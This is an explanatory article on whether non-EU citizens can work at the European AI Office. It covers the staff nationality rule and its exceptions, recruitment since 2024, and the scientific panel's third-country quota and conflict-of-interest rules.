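# EU citizenship requirements for AI Office jobs, and the roles open to non-EU safety experts

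## Do you have to be an EU citizen to work at the AI Office?

You normally have to be an EU citizen, because the European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which hires under staff rules that require citizenship of an EU member state. The same rules allow exceptions, which the Commission promised to use generously for British staff after Brexit. In 2023 it used one to appoint an American as its chief competition economist, though she withdrew eight days later.

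The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, inside DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy. The office implements the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) lists the office's powers, which include requesting documents from the companies that build these models, running evaluations, investigating possible infringements and requesting corrective action. Many AI safety researchers also evaluate models as their job, and many of them are American, British or Canadian citizens.

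### The kinds of staff

The rules for Commission staff are in the European Union's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC), laying down the Staff Regulations* (1962), which the EU has amended many times since. It has two parts. The Staff Regulations cover permanent officials, and the Conditions of Employment cover people on contracts. Four categories matter here:

- Officials hold permanent posts. Most enter through a competition, which is a selection by tests, qualifications or both.
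- Temporary agents have a contract but fill a post that appears in the institution's budget. Some of these posts are themselves temporary. An agent who fills a permanent post can stay for four years at most, with one renewal of up to two years.
- Contract agents work outside the list of budgeted posts. The highest of their four function groups covers administrative, advisory and technical work under the supervision of officials or temporary agents, and normally requires a degree. Most advertised AI Office jobs are for contract agents.
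- Special advisers assist an institution because of their special qualifications, and may have another paid job at the same time.

### What the rule requires

Under Article 27 of the Staff Regulations, EU institutions must aim to recruit able and honest officials "on the broadest possible geographical basis" from among nationals of the member states. They cannot reserve a post for nationals of one member state, but they can take measures when they observe a significant imbalance between nationalities. The European Commission (2025) adopted a decision for that purpose. The decision relies on a guiding rate for each member state, which indicates the minimum presence its nationals should have among Commission staff. Canadians and Americans have no guiding rate, so efforts to improve geographical balance don't help them.

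Article 28(a) requires an official to be a national of a member state, "unless an exception is authorized by the appointing authority" (the person or body with power to appoint officials), and to enjoy full rights as a citizen. An exception removes only the nationality requirement. The candidate must still have met any military service obligations, supply character references, be physically fit and, for most posts, pass a competition. They must also have a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another.

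The nationality condition and its exception clause also apply to staff hired on contracts, under Article 12(2)(a) of the Conditions of Employment for temporary agents and Article 82(3)(a) for contract agents. In both cases, the authority that the institution has designated to sign contracts decides whether to make an exception.

Under Article 82(4), the authority may waive documentary proof of nationality for a contract agent's first contract if the engagement lasts no more than three months. The person must still be an EU national or have an exception. An agent who deliberately gives false information about nationality, and gets the job because of it, faces dismissal without notice under Articles 50 and 119.

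Under Article 47, a temporary agent who stops being an EU national while employed loses the job after a notice period, unless the authority grants an exception. Article 119 applies the same rule to contract agents.

Suppose that four researchers apply for the same contract agent job at the AI Office:

- A Canadian who speaks English and French meets the language condition but not the nationality condition, and needs an exception.
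- A Norwegian is in the same position. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, as do Iceland and Liechtenstein, but it is not a member state of the Union. (The AI Act's scientific panel treats nationals of these three countries differently.)
- A Briton who has lived in Belgium for twenty years also needs an exception, because the condition concerns citizenship and not residence. Acquiring Belgian citizenship would solve the problem.
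- A dual citizen of the United States and Ireland meets the condition. The rule asks for the nationality of one member state and has no bar on a second passport.

### Who can make an exception, and how often it happens

The Commission has divided this power by rank. The European Commission's *Annex I to Commission Decision C(2010) 3680* (2010) shows in tables who decides what in staff matters. The possible decision-makers are the Commission as a body, the commissioner responsible for human resources, the Director-General for Human Resources and the Director-General of the department concerned. For officials and most temporary agents, exemptions for directors need a higher authority than those for heads of unit, which need a higher authority than those for ordinary administrators. For contract agents, one authority decides for all grades.

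These tables do not list heads of unit among the decision-makers, so under this scheme an AI Office manager at that level who wanted to hire the Canadian would have to persuade someone more senior. The tables are older than the AI Office, however, and the Commission may have reassigned the powers since.

The law sets no criteria for granting an exception. In particular cases, the Commission has cited the interests of the service, for British contract staff, and a rare specialist profile, for the chief economist. Either reason could apply to an expert in testing advanced AI models, but exceptions are discretionary and no candidate has a right to one.

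There are no clear figures on how often the Commission grants exceptions to the nationality rule. It must report every year on its temporary and contract staff, including numbers, types of post and geographical balance, but the law does not require it to count these exceptions. *Midsummer Night's Nightmare*, a 2023 commentary on the chief economist affair by the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie, gives a rough idea, describing past exceptions as "extremely limited". The union is not neutral, since it wants exceptions to stay limited, but it knows the institution from the inside.

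No exception for an AI Office post was found. That is weak evidence that none exists, because institutions publish individual appointment decisions to their staff and have no general duty to announce them publicly.

Research posts follow the same rule, including those at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Conditions of Employment class people on posts paid from the research budget as temporary agents, so Article 12 applies to them. The European Commission's *AA Table (Annex II)*, which allocates staff powers at the centre, also has an entry for exemption from the nationality requirement, which suggests that the centre's posts are not open to everybody. It is unclear whether the centre grants exemptions more readily than other departments.

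### British staff after Brexit

Because of Brexit, the Commission used the exception clause for existing staff. British staff with no second nationality would stop meeting the citizenship condition when the United Kingdom left the EU, and the Commission decided in advance how to treat them. The European Commission's *Décisions administratives et budgétaires prises par la Commission* (2018) contains its commitments, dated 28 March 2018. An English version appears in USF's *the British nationality after Brexit*, on the website of a federation of EU staff unions.

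The Commission made a firmer promise to British officials. Article 49 of the Staff Regulations lets the appointing authority require an official who no longer meets the nationality condition to resign. The Commission undertook not to use this power against British officials, except in specific justified cases such as a conflict of interest or an international obligation.

The Commission believed the law required it to examine each temporary or contract agent's case separately. It promised "generous and transparent use" of exceptions and said it would judge them by the interests of the service. A British contract agent could therefore expect sympathetic treatment but had no guarantee. The federation USF acknowledged in *Internal Competitions for UK members* that the Commission had kept its commitments.

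The same article describes a dispute over internal competitions, which are open to people who already work for the institution and are one of the few ways for a contract agent to become a permanent official. According to USF, the Commission informally told British staff that forthcoming internal competitions would admit only nationals of member states. Under Article 82(7), contract agents in the three higher function groups can enter these competitions after three years of service, but only for certain grades. The number appointed at those grades cannot exceed 5% of all appointments made that year to the function groups of officials concerned.

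USF objected that a move to a new grade or category was a promotion, not an "appointment", so Article 28 did not apply. It added that Article 28 allows exceptions in any case, and that Article 29, on internal competitions, could be read broadly enough to include all the institution's staff. It also found it hard to understand how the Commission could keep people on despite their nationality and then exclude them because of it.

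The first argument is reasonable for a British official who wants a higher category, since they have already been appointed once. It is much weaker for a contract agent, who would become an official for the first time, because Article 28 governs that step. The point about exceptions is correct, but it shows only that the Commission could have admitted British staff, not that it had to.

The Brexit case shows that the Commission will grant exceptions when it sees a good reason, and that it accepts non-EU nationals in its offices. This is only partly encouraging for outsiders, because the British staff had met the citizenship condition when they were hired and the Commission had an obvious interest in keeping them, neither of which applies to a new applicant from Toronto. The dispute over competitions also suggests that an exception for one contract may not lead to a permanent career.

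### The American chief economist

The appointment of Fiona Scott Morton is a closer comparison, because she came from outside the Commission. In March 2023 the Commission advertised for a chief economist in its competition department, as a temporary agent at a senior grade. According to Renouveau & Démocratie, the Commission authorised an exception to the citizenship requirement in Article 12(2)(a) when it launched the procedure, which it had never done before for this post. Non-EU candidates could therefore apply from the start. Eleven people applied in total, of whom four were eligible, including three EU nationals.

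The European Commission announced on 11 July 2023, in *Appointment of new Chief Competition Economist*, that Fiona Scott Morton, an American professor at Yale, would start in the post on 1 September. Politico described her as the first person from outside the EU to take such a senior Commission post. Three days after the announcement, the leaders of four political groups in the European Parliament asked the Commission to reconsider. A spokeswoman replied that there was no reason to, according to Agence Europe's *Despite criticism, European Commission is maintaining appointment of American Fiona Scott Morton*.

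Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition, defended the choice before a parliamentary committee on 18 July. She said the job needed a rare specialist, that the EU should not deprive itself of the best economic advice, and that the chief economist advised but took no decisions. Committee members did not believe the Commission could find nobody suitable among 450 million Europeans. Five commissioners then asked for a reassessment. On 19 July Scott Morton withdrew, citing the political controversy, according to Agence Europe's *Fiona Scott Morton withdraws from role of Chief Economist*.

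*Should an American be allowed to be a top EU economist?* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that, besides her nationality, she faced scrutiny over past consulting for large technology companies, as the EU was preparing to apply new rules to those companies. Members of the Parliament also raised security clearance, since they expected the chief economist to see confidential EU information and thought that only a member state could clear her. Vestager answered that the job did not necessarily require clearance.

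When the Commission advertised the post again in 2024, it required EU citizenship, as PYMNTS reported.

The Commission could still hire a non-EU safety researcher, because the exception was never struck down. The appointment failed for political reasons, and a junior contract agent would be unlikely to attract the attention of a president or five commissioners. Vestager's point about advice without decision-making power would also apply fairly well to a contract agent, who works under supervision. But the other objections could easily come up again, because the AI Office investigates AI companies. A candidate who has worked for one of them, or who would need access to sensitive files, would face similar questions.

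### Special advisers, seconded experts and trainees

The nationality rule is less strict, or at least less clear, for people who work with the Commission but are not officials, temporary agents or contract agents.

The Conditions of Employment contain no nationality condition for special advisers. Article 5 defines the role by qualifications. Article 123 covers pay and provides for contracts of up to two years, which can be renewed. Article 124 lists the parts of the Staff Regulations that apply to advisers. The list includes duties of independence and confidentiality, but not Articles 27 and 28.

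The Commission seems to have been stricter in practice. Its 2010 tables include an "exemption from the requirement to be a national" for special advisers and cite Article 123, although that article has no such requirement. The requirement may come from the Commission's own rules for advisers, decisions C(2007) 6655 and C(2014) 541. A non-EU candidate should ask about those rules before assuming they are eligible.

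Special advisers work an average of around 25 days a year, paid or unpaid, and must declare that they have no conflict of interest (European Commission, 2026). Most advise a commissioner personally. Anu Bradford, for example, has a contract until March 2027 to advise Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, on subjects that include digital regulation and the geopolitics of AI. The Commission also lists the Swiss explorer Bertrand Piccard, who advises on energy. Unless he also holds an EU passport, his appointment suggests that Swiss citizens can become special advisers.

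Seconded national experts work at the Commission on loan from a public body, and stay on that employer's payroll and in its social security system. Commission Decision C(2008) 6866 governs the scheme, and the AI Office's 2024 notice summarises the eligibility criteria: three years of relevant professional experience, at least a year with the current employer, and an employer that is a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. A university or independent research institute can qualify by special derogation. The criteria include a language rule for experts from third countries, so the scheme as a whole does not exclude them.

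The AI Office has nevertheless opened its own secondments to fewer countries. The 2024 notice was open only to EU member states, and its boxes for EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) and other third countries were blank. The European Commission (2025) left the same boxes blank in an AI Office notice with a November 2025 deadline. Other departments sometimes tick them. In a list of vacancies from the same month, the European Commission (2025) opened a defence industry post to Norway, while the DG CONNECT posts shown were open only to member states.

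Candidates cannot apply for a secondment by themselves. In a July 2026 letter inviting applications, Charalambous (2026), a head of unit in the Commission's human resources department, wrote that the Commission would consider only applications sent by a country's Permanent Representation (its embassy to the EU). It is unclear whether a non-EU citizen who works for an EU government, such as a Canadian at a German ministry, would be eligible. The criteria in the AI Office notice concern the employer, experience and languages, but the notice also asks candidates to state their nationality. Candidates in this position could ask their employer's contact at the Permanent Representation before spending time on an application.

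The Conditions of Employment do not list trainees as a category of staff, so Articles 12 and 82 do not apply to them. The Commission sets their terms separately. Its main scheme, the Blue Book traineeship, has previously accepted a limited number of people from outside the EU. Non-EU students and recent graduates can check the current call for the number of places and the conditions.

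## How has the citizenship rule affected AI Office hiring since 2024?

The citizenship rule has applied to AI Office recruitment since the first round in March 2024, so researchers from outside the EU have had almost no way to join the staff. It has also made technical experts harder to find, although pay and slow procedures probably matter more. The office now has more than 140 staff. The Commission expects to hire about 40 contract agents for the office in 2027, including AI safety specialists, and all of them must be EU citizens.

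### The first recruitment rounds

The AI Office grew out of an existing Commission unit. In May 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that the office would employ 140 people and that the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of them.

Recruitment started on 7 March 2024 with two calls, one for technology specialists and one for administrative assistants. According to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024), the specialist call was for research scientists, computer scientists, engineers and hardware specialists with proven technical experience in AI. Experience in model testing, alignment or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) was a strong asset.

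The technology specialists were contract agents in function group IV, with a first contract of one year. A summary of the call on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which is run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, lists EU citizenship first among the essential requirements. Candidates also needed a master's degree in a relevant field and at least a year of technical experience, and they had just under three weeks to apply. The citizenship requirement also covered the assistants, because the staff rules apply it at every level.

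In December 2024 the Commission opened two more calls, for legal officers and policy officers, under the same legal condition. Both were calls for expression of interest, the procedure it normally uses for contract agents. It was still recruiting from the March calls then, according to its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Someone who applied as a technology specialist in March could therefore still have been waiting nine months later.

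The Commission also advertises some posts for temporary agents. In May 2025, it advertised one in unit A.2, which prepares guidance and implementing legislation under the AI Act (European Commission, 2025).

### The scientific adviser and the head of AI Safety

Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that the senior posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the AI Safety unit were vacant when the office opened. The Commission has since filled both, but it took a long time.

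The AI Safety unit had no permanent head for about eighteen months. In December 2025 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked for someone already working in the EU institutions. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that few officials would have the scientific credentials, and that the office would struggle to attract technical talent without a well-qualified leader. They seem to have been right about the first point, since the Commission found nobody suitable inside and opened the search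 to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. The internal search excluded far more people than the citizenship rule did, because it also shut out EU citizens at universities and companies.

The external vacancy was open from 15 November to 13 December 2024. The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the post as a temporary agent at AD13, a senior grade. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) estimates basic pay at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month.

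By May 2025 the Commission had received dozens of applications for lead scientific adviser but had not appointed anyone. In *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025), the Commission said it would prefer a candidate from a European country. This is looser than the legal condition, because it is only a preference and could include European countries outside the EU. But the Commission may only have been describing the rule loosely, so the statement is weak evidence that it was considering an exception.

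The Commission eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling complex systems, as Lead Scientific Advisor. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* is undated, but it places the appointment when the EU was starting to enforce key provisions of the AI Act, which suggests the summer of 2026. The Commission's list of scientific panel members gives his country as Italy. If he is an Italian citizen, the Commission could hire him from a British university without an exception to the citizenship rule.

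### How many people work at the AI Office?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff at the latest count, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, June 2026). More than 40 worked in the AI Safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Other counts of the safety team are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people in late July. The New York Times found about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

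The office therefore took about two years to reach the size that the Commission had announced in May 2024. It had 100 staff in May 2025 and aimed for 140 by the end of that year, according to Kroet. By the autumn it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 before January, which would have brought it to about 160, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Virkkunen's figure suggests that the office fell short of this.

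The Commission is still expanding the AI Office. In November 2025, MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement. On 31 July 2026, two days before the office gained its full enforcement powers, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that it was adding 38 people. It is unclear whether these 38 are part of the 53.

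### The July 2026 call for contract agents

In July 2026 the Commission opened its most relevant call for safety researchers so far. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 jobs for contract agents during 2027, all to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The number depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment.

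The 40 jobs are for technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists in function group IV, and paralegals in function group III. Most recruits will join the AI Safety unit or the unit for regulation and compliance.

AI safety specialists are one of ten kinds of technology specialist in the call. The Commission wants people who know about model evaluations, red teaming, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment, jailbreaking or safety monitoring. The call has a separate entry for experts in particular risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Recruits may build and run evaluations of general-purpose AI models and join the teams that investigate possible infringements.

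The call accepts only EU citizens with full civic rights and mentions no exception. The staff rules still allow exceptions, but the Commission has not invited non-EU candidates to rely on them, although it did when it advertised for a chief economist in 2023.

EU citizens also have to meet several other conditions:

- They need two official EU languages. In a separate European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026) notice, for an AI Office assistant, the minimum is C1 (advanced) in one and B2 (upper intermediate) in the other. English counts as one of them, but an Irish researcher who speaks only English would still fail this condition.
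- They must pass the CAST, a computer-based multiple-choice test for contract agents run by EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. They only need to be registered in the EPSO database when they apply, and may take the test later if the Commission considers them a good match.
- The first contract lasts one year. The Commission can extend it, but only up to six years in total.
- Rules on conflicts of interest apply, which could matter to people who have worked for an AI company.

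The technology profile has no stated minimum experience, whereas the 2024 call required a year. Legal officers need at least two years of experience if they have a master's degree, or three if they have a bachelor's. If their degree is from outside the EU, at least one member state must recognise it.

The call closed on 8 September 2026. The Commission will keep the applications in a database and consult it whenever a post becomes vacant. EPSO registration for contract agents is always open, but registering does not replace an application to this call.

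Basic pay for function group IV ranges from €4,449 to €9,335 a month on the scale that took effect in July 2025, or roughly €53,000 to €112,000 a year. The EU normally updates the scale every year, so contracts that start in 2027 may pay slightly more. Staff pay an EU tax on their salaries and may receive expatriation and family allowances. For the 2024 call, artificialintelligenceact.eu estimated a net monthly salary of €4,180 for somebody with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner. The estimate was €6,170 for somebody with more than five years' experience who moved with a partner and two young children.

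### How much does the rule explain the hiring difficulties?

The nationality rule is one of several causes, and probably not the largest. This is a judgement based on interviews and the recruitment record, because there seem to be no public figures on how many qualified people the rule excludes.

Commission staff, including those at the AI Office, must be EU citizens unless the appointing authority makes an exception. Transformer's 2025 article, the most detailed account of the problem, states the rule less precisely, as a requirement that everybody at the Commission be a European citizen.

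The rule reduces the number of candidates. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small, and that the office would struggle to fill posts even if it had the capacity to hire more people. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that few people have the rare expertise the office needs, are willing to live in Brussels and are also EU citizens.

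Pay is a problem even for candidates who are EU citizens. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in recent AI Office vacancies, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. Baneth added that the Commission's rigid pay scales left little room to offer more.

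Hiring procedures are also slow. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Opening the jobs to non-EU citizens would not speed up hiring and might slow it down, because each exception needs a decision from someone senior.

Location also affects hiring. According to Pal, European experts often move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer cities with a bigger AI industry, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

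Transformer also described pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, which it said had slowed hiring and narrowed the choice of candidates. Baneth doubted that there was a fixed requirement and thought "an implicit political desire" more likely. There are no quotas, but the policy is partly explicit. In its 2026 notice for an assistant, the European Commission encourages applications from 14 under-represented member states, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but says it will recruit on merit and reserve no posts for any nationality. It is unclear how much this policy affects hiring decisions.

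The office has hired good people despite these problems. It recruited 27 technology specialists in its two technical hiring rounds in 2024, according to Transformer. The safety unit's early staff included Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. The office can therefore recruit from leading institutions abroad, as long as the person is an EU citizen.

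The causes also reinforce each other. If many qualified EU citizens turn down the pay, the AI Office would benefit from a larger pool of candidates, which the citizenship rule prevents. But even with an exception, an American evaluator would need a second EU language and have to accept a one-year contract in Brussels, so relaxing the rule might bring in fewer people than the size of the American AI workforce suggests.

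### The comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a more open policy, advertising that it can work with "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles. Transformer reported that the institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, when the AI Office had more than 125. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. These figures date from 2025, and both organisations may have changed since.

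The institute has grown faster, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to nationality. The institute opened earlier, in 2023, had more money, and could pay above normal civil service rates. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a startup, and it avoided much of the usual bureaucracy. It is also in London, where many AI researchers live.

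The two bodies also do different work. The institute studies advanced models and had no equivalent law to enforce, while the AI Office needs lawyers, policy officers and investigators. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. They presumably had EU citizenship, so they must have left for reasons other than the rule, such as pay or the work itself.

### Should the Commission relax the rule?

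Politicians argued for the rule most forcefully during the 2023 dispute over the choice of an American as chief economist. Kroet recalled that French president Emmanuel Macron criticised the choice of a non-EU candidate for a post that would have given her a say in fines on large American technology companies. The loyalty argument is that the EU should not depend on a foreign citizen when its interests conflict with those of that person's country.

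The citizenship rule applies to the AI Office too. The office supervises American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the Commission can fine them or cut off their access to the EU market. ABC News noted that earlier fines on American companies had annoyed President Trump. An American investigator could come under pressure from home, or companies and politicians could question the investigator's impartiality even if they did nothing wrong.

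Another concern is security, which Members of the Parliament raised in 2023. AI Office staff may see confidential information about how models work and where they are vulnerable. A further argument, based on accountability, is that people who use public powers on behalf of EU citizens should belong to the public they serve.

These arguments are fairly strong for people who lead investigations or recommend fines, but weaker for a technical specialist who builds evaluations under supervision. Citizenship is also a crude test of loyalty. A French engineer who owns shares in an American AI company has a clearer conflict of interest than a Canadian academic who owns none, and the Commission has separate rules for such conflicts. The Commission also trusts non-EU experts to sit on its scientific panel if they make declarations of confidentiality.

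The case for relaxing the rule is mainly about expertise. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that regulators need people who understand in detail how companies train and deploy models, for example to set computing thresholds or decide what an audit should cover. If the supply of EU citizens with this knowledge is as small as Pal says, the rule could lead to worse evaluations and weaker enforcement. Neither Law nor Pal called for abolishing the rule. The British policy is a possible compromise, since it opens many technical roles, but not necessarily all roles, to foreigners.

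Critics have mostly asked for more staff. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 people. In 2026 eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). More posts would help non-EU researchers only if the Commission also made exceptions to the citizenship rule. It could authorise these for specialised technical posts when it opens a call, without changing the law.

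## Can a non-EU expert join the scientific panel?

Yes, a non-EU expert can join the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose AI models. Up to 12 members can come from outside the EU and the EEA-EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and 11 already do. Applications for the current panel closed in September 2025, so anyone who didn't apply by then will probably have to wait for the next panel, which should start in mid-2028.

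Panel members are not Commission staff, so the citizenship condition in the staff rules does not apply to them. They serve in a personal capacity, and most work in academia.

### How the quota works

Article 68 of the AI Act tells the Commission to set up the panel and choose its members for their expertise, with a fair balance of gender and geography. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Article 3 of that regulation sets three limits:

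- The panel can have at most 60 members. The Commission fixes the number for each term after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit.
- At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU or EEA-EFTA countries.
- Each of those 30 countries must have between one and three members, provided that suitable people apply and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs.

Four-fifths of 60 is 48, which leaves up to 12 places for third-country nationals (people with citizenship of neither an EU nor an EEA-EFTA country). These places are not reserved for them, so the Commission could legally have appointed none. On a panel of 40, the maximum would be eight.

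As under the staff rules, experts are classed by citizenship, not residence. A French researcher in California counts towards the 48, while a Canadian in Paris counts towards the 12. Somebody with both British and Irish citizenship should count towards the 48.

Swiss citizens compete for the 12 places because Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the European Economic Area. However, the European Commission's press release *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) said loosely that 80% of the experts must come from EU or EFTA states.

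Kai Zenner, who advises the German MEP Axel Voss, writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the national quotas came from the member states, which had to approve the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert in advanced AI. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for countries without a suitable candidate and to pick the best people from Europe and abroad. The Commission found an expert from every EU member state, and Liechtenstein is the only country covered by the quotas without a panel member.

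### Who has the third-country seats?

The European Commission publishes a list of the 60 members with one country beside each name. It contains 49 people from EU or EEA-EFTA countries and 11 from elsewhere:

| Country | Members |
|---|---|
| Canada | Yoshua Bengio, Jassi Pannu |
| United Kingdom | Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton |
| United States | Miles Brundage, Michael Chen |
| Australia | Cassidy Nelson |
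| China | Zhijing Jin |
| Egypt | Sahar Abdelnabi |
| Switzerland | Vincent Lenders |
| Ukraine | Maksym Andriushchenko |

The list leaves out second nationalities, so some of the 49 may also be citizens of a third country.

The regulation's limit of three members per country applies only to EU and EEA-EFTA countries. But the Commission says it chose at most three nationals from any country, and no third country has more than two. An American who applies for the next panel will therefore probably compete for two or three seats, not 12.

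### Can a non-EU expert join before 2028?

Only a few people have a chance of joining. The European Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, and they serve for two years. If a member resigns or is dismissed before then, the Commission normally takes the replacement from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat, though it can open a new call if necessary.

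With 49 members from EU or EEA-EFTA countries and 11 from elsewhere, the panel has room for exactly one more third-country national:

- If a third-country member leaves, another third-country national can take the seat. The split stays at 49 and 11.
- If an EU member leaves, a third-country national can take that seat too. The split becomes 48 and 12, which is exactly four-fifths.
- If a second EU member then leaves, the replacement must come from an EU or EEA-EFTA country, because 47 out of 60 is only 78%.

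The Commission must also aim to preserve the panel's balance of expertise, geography and gender. If the only Maltese member left, the Commission would probably look for another Maltese expert first. It would have more freedom in replacing one of the three Germans.

One seat may become free soon because Alessandro Abate, one of three Italians on the panel, is now the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. The Commission still listed him as a panel member when it updated the list on 5 November 2026. It is unclear whether he will keep his seat, but it would be odd for him to advise the office as an outside expert while working for it.

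Everyone else has to wait for the next call. The first one opened on 16 June 2025, almost a year before the Commission announced the members. On the same timetable, the next would open around mid-2027, though this is only an estimate. The Commission can also renew current members, which would leave fewer open seats.

### What qualifications do you need?

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) states that "EU citizenship is not a requirement". It asked candidates for:

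- a doctorate in a relevant field, or "equivalent experience"
- a professional record with "proven scientific impact", either in AI research or in the study of AI's effects
- expertise in at least one of eight areas
- independence from AI providers.

The eight areas cover most of AI safety. They include model evaluation, risk assessment, technical safeguards, offensive cyber capabilities, the security of AI companies and the measurement of computing power. One area covers misuse and other systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons. Another covers risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deceptive behaviour, self-replication and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors).

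The call does not define "equivalent experience" or "proven scientific impact". A researcher without a doctorate can apply, but will probably need well-known papers, benchmarks or evaluations. Zenner says hundreds of people applied in 2025, so competition is strong.

The language requirement is much easier to meet than the one for AI Office staff, who need two official EU languages. The panel normally works in English, and the call does not require a second language.

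The application required only a statement of motivation of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests. Candidates could add a statement from a public authority in an EU or EEA-EFTA country confirming their expertise. Researchers working outside those countries might struggle to get one, but it was optional.

### Do ties to AI companies rule you out?

A current job or contract with an AI company normally does, but past work doesn't. Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. This goes well beyond the leading AI companies, since a small firm that sells an AI tool to hospitals is also a provider. The call applied the rule from the day a person applied until the end of the term. In practice:

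- An employee of an AI company cannot apply, even if they plan to leave before the panel starts.
- A freelance red-teamer who tests models under contract for an AI company has the same problem, and would need to end the contract before applying.
- A former employee can apply, but must declare relevant jobs from the past five years. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024.
- A researcher whose university or nonprofit receives money from an AI company can apply if they have no contract with the company themselves. They must declare the funding, and the Commission decides whether it creates a conflict of interest.

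The call rules out any contractual relationship with a provider, which, taken literally, would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The implementing regulation refers instead to relationships that could affect a member's independence, impartiality and objectivity. The regulation is the binding text, so a chatbot subscription should not disqualify an applicant. A paid consulting or testing contract probably would under either text.

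Candidates must also declare expert testimony, patents that the panel's work might affect, and investments of more than €10,000 in a relevant company. The investment requirement may apply to former employees who still own shares. The form also covers the interests of partners, children and parents.

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings or votes. It publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and can lose their seat if they take a job with a provider.

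Zenner argued before the panel was selected that the best AI experts often have some contact with industry, through research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work. He thought this was acceptable as long as enough members had no such ties. The rule allows for grants but is stricter about contracts, which excludes some of the people who know the newest models best. But the panel has already helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would be hard to trust those questions if members were working for either company.

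### What can members do?

Third-country nationals on the panel have the same vote as other members. The regulation would also allow one of them to be chair, although the current chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is listed under Ireland and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, under Belgium.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

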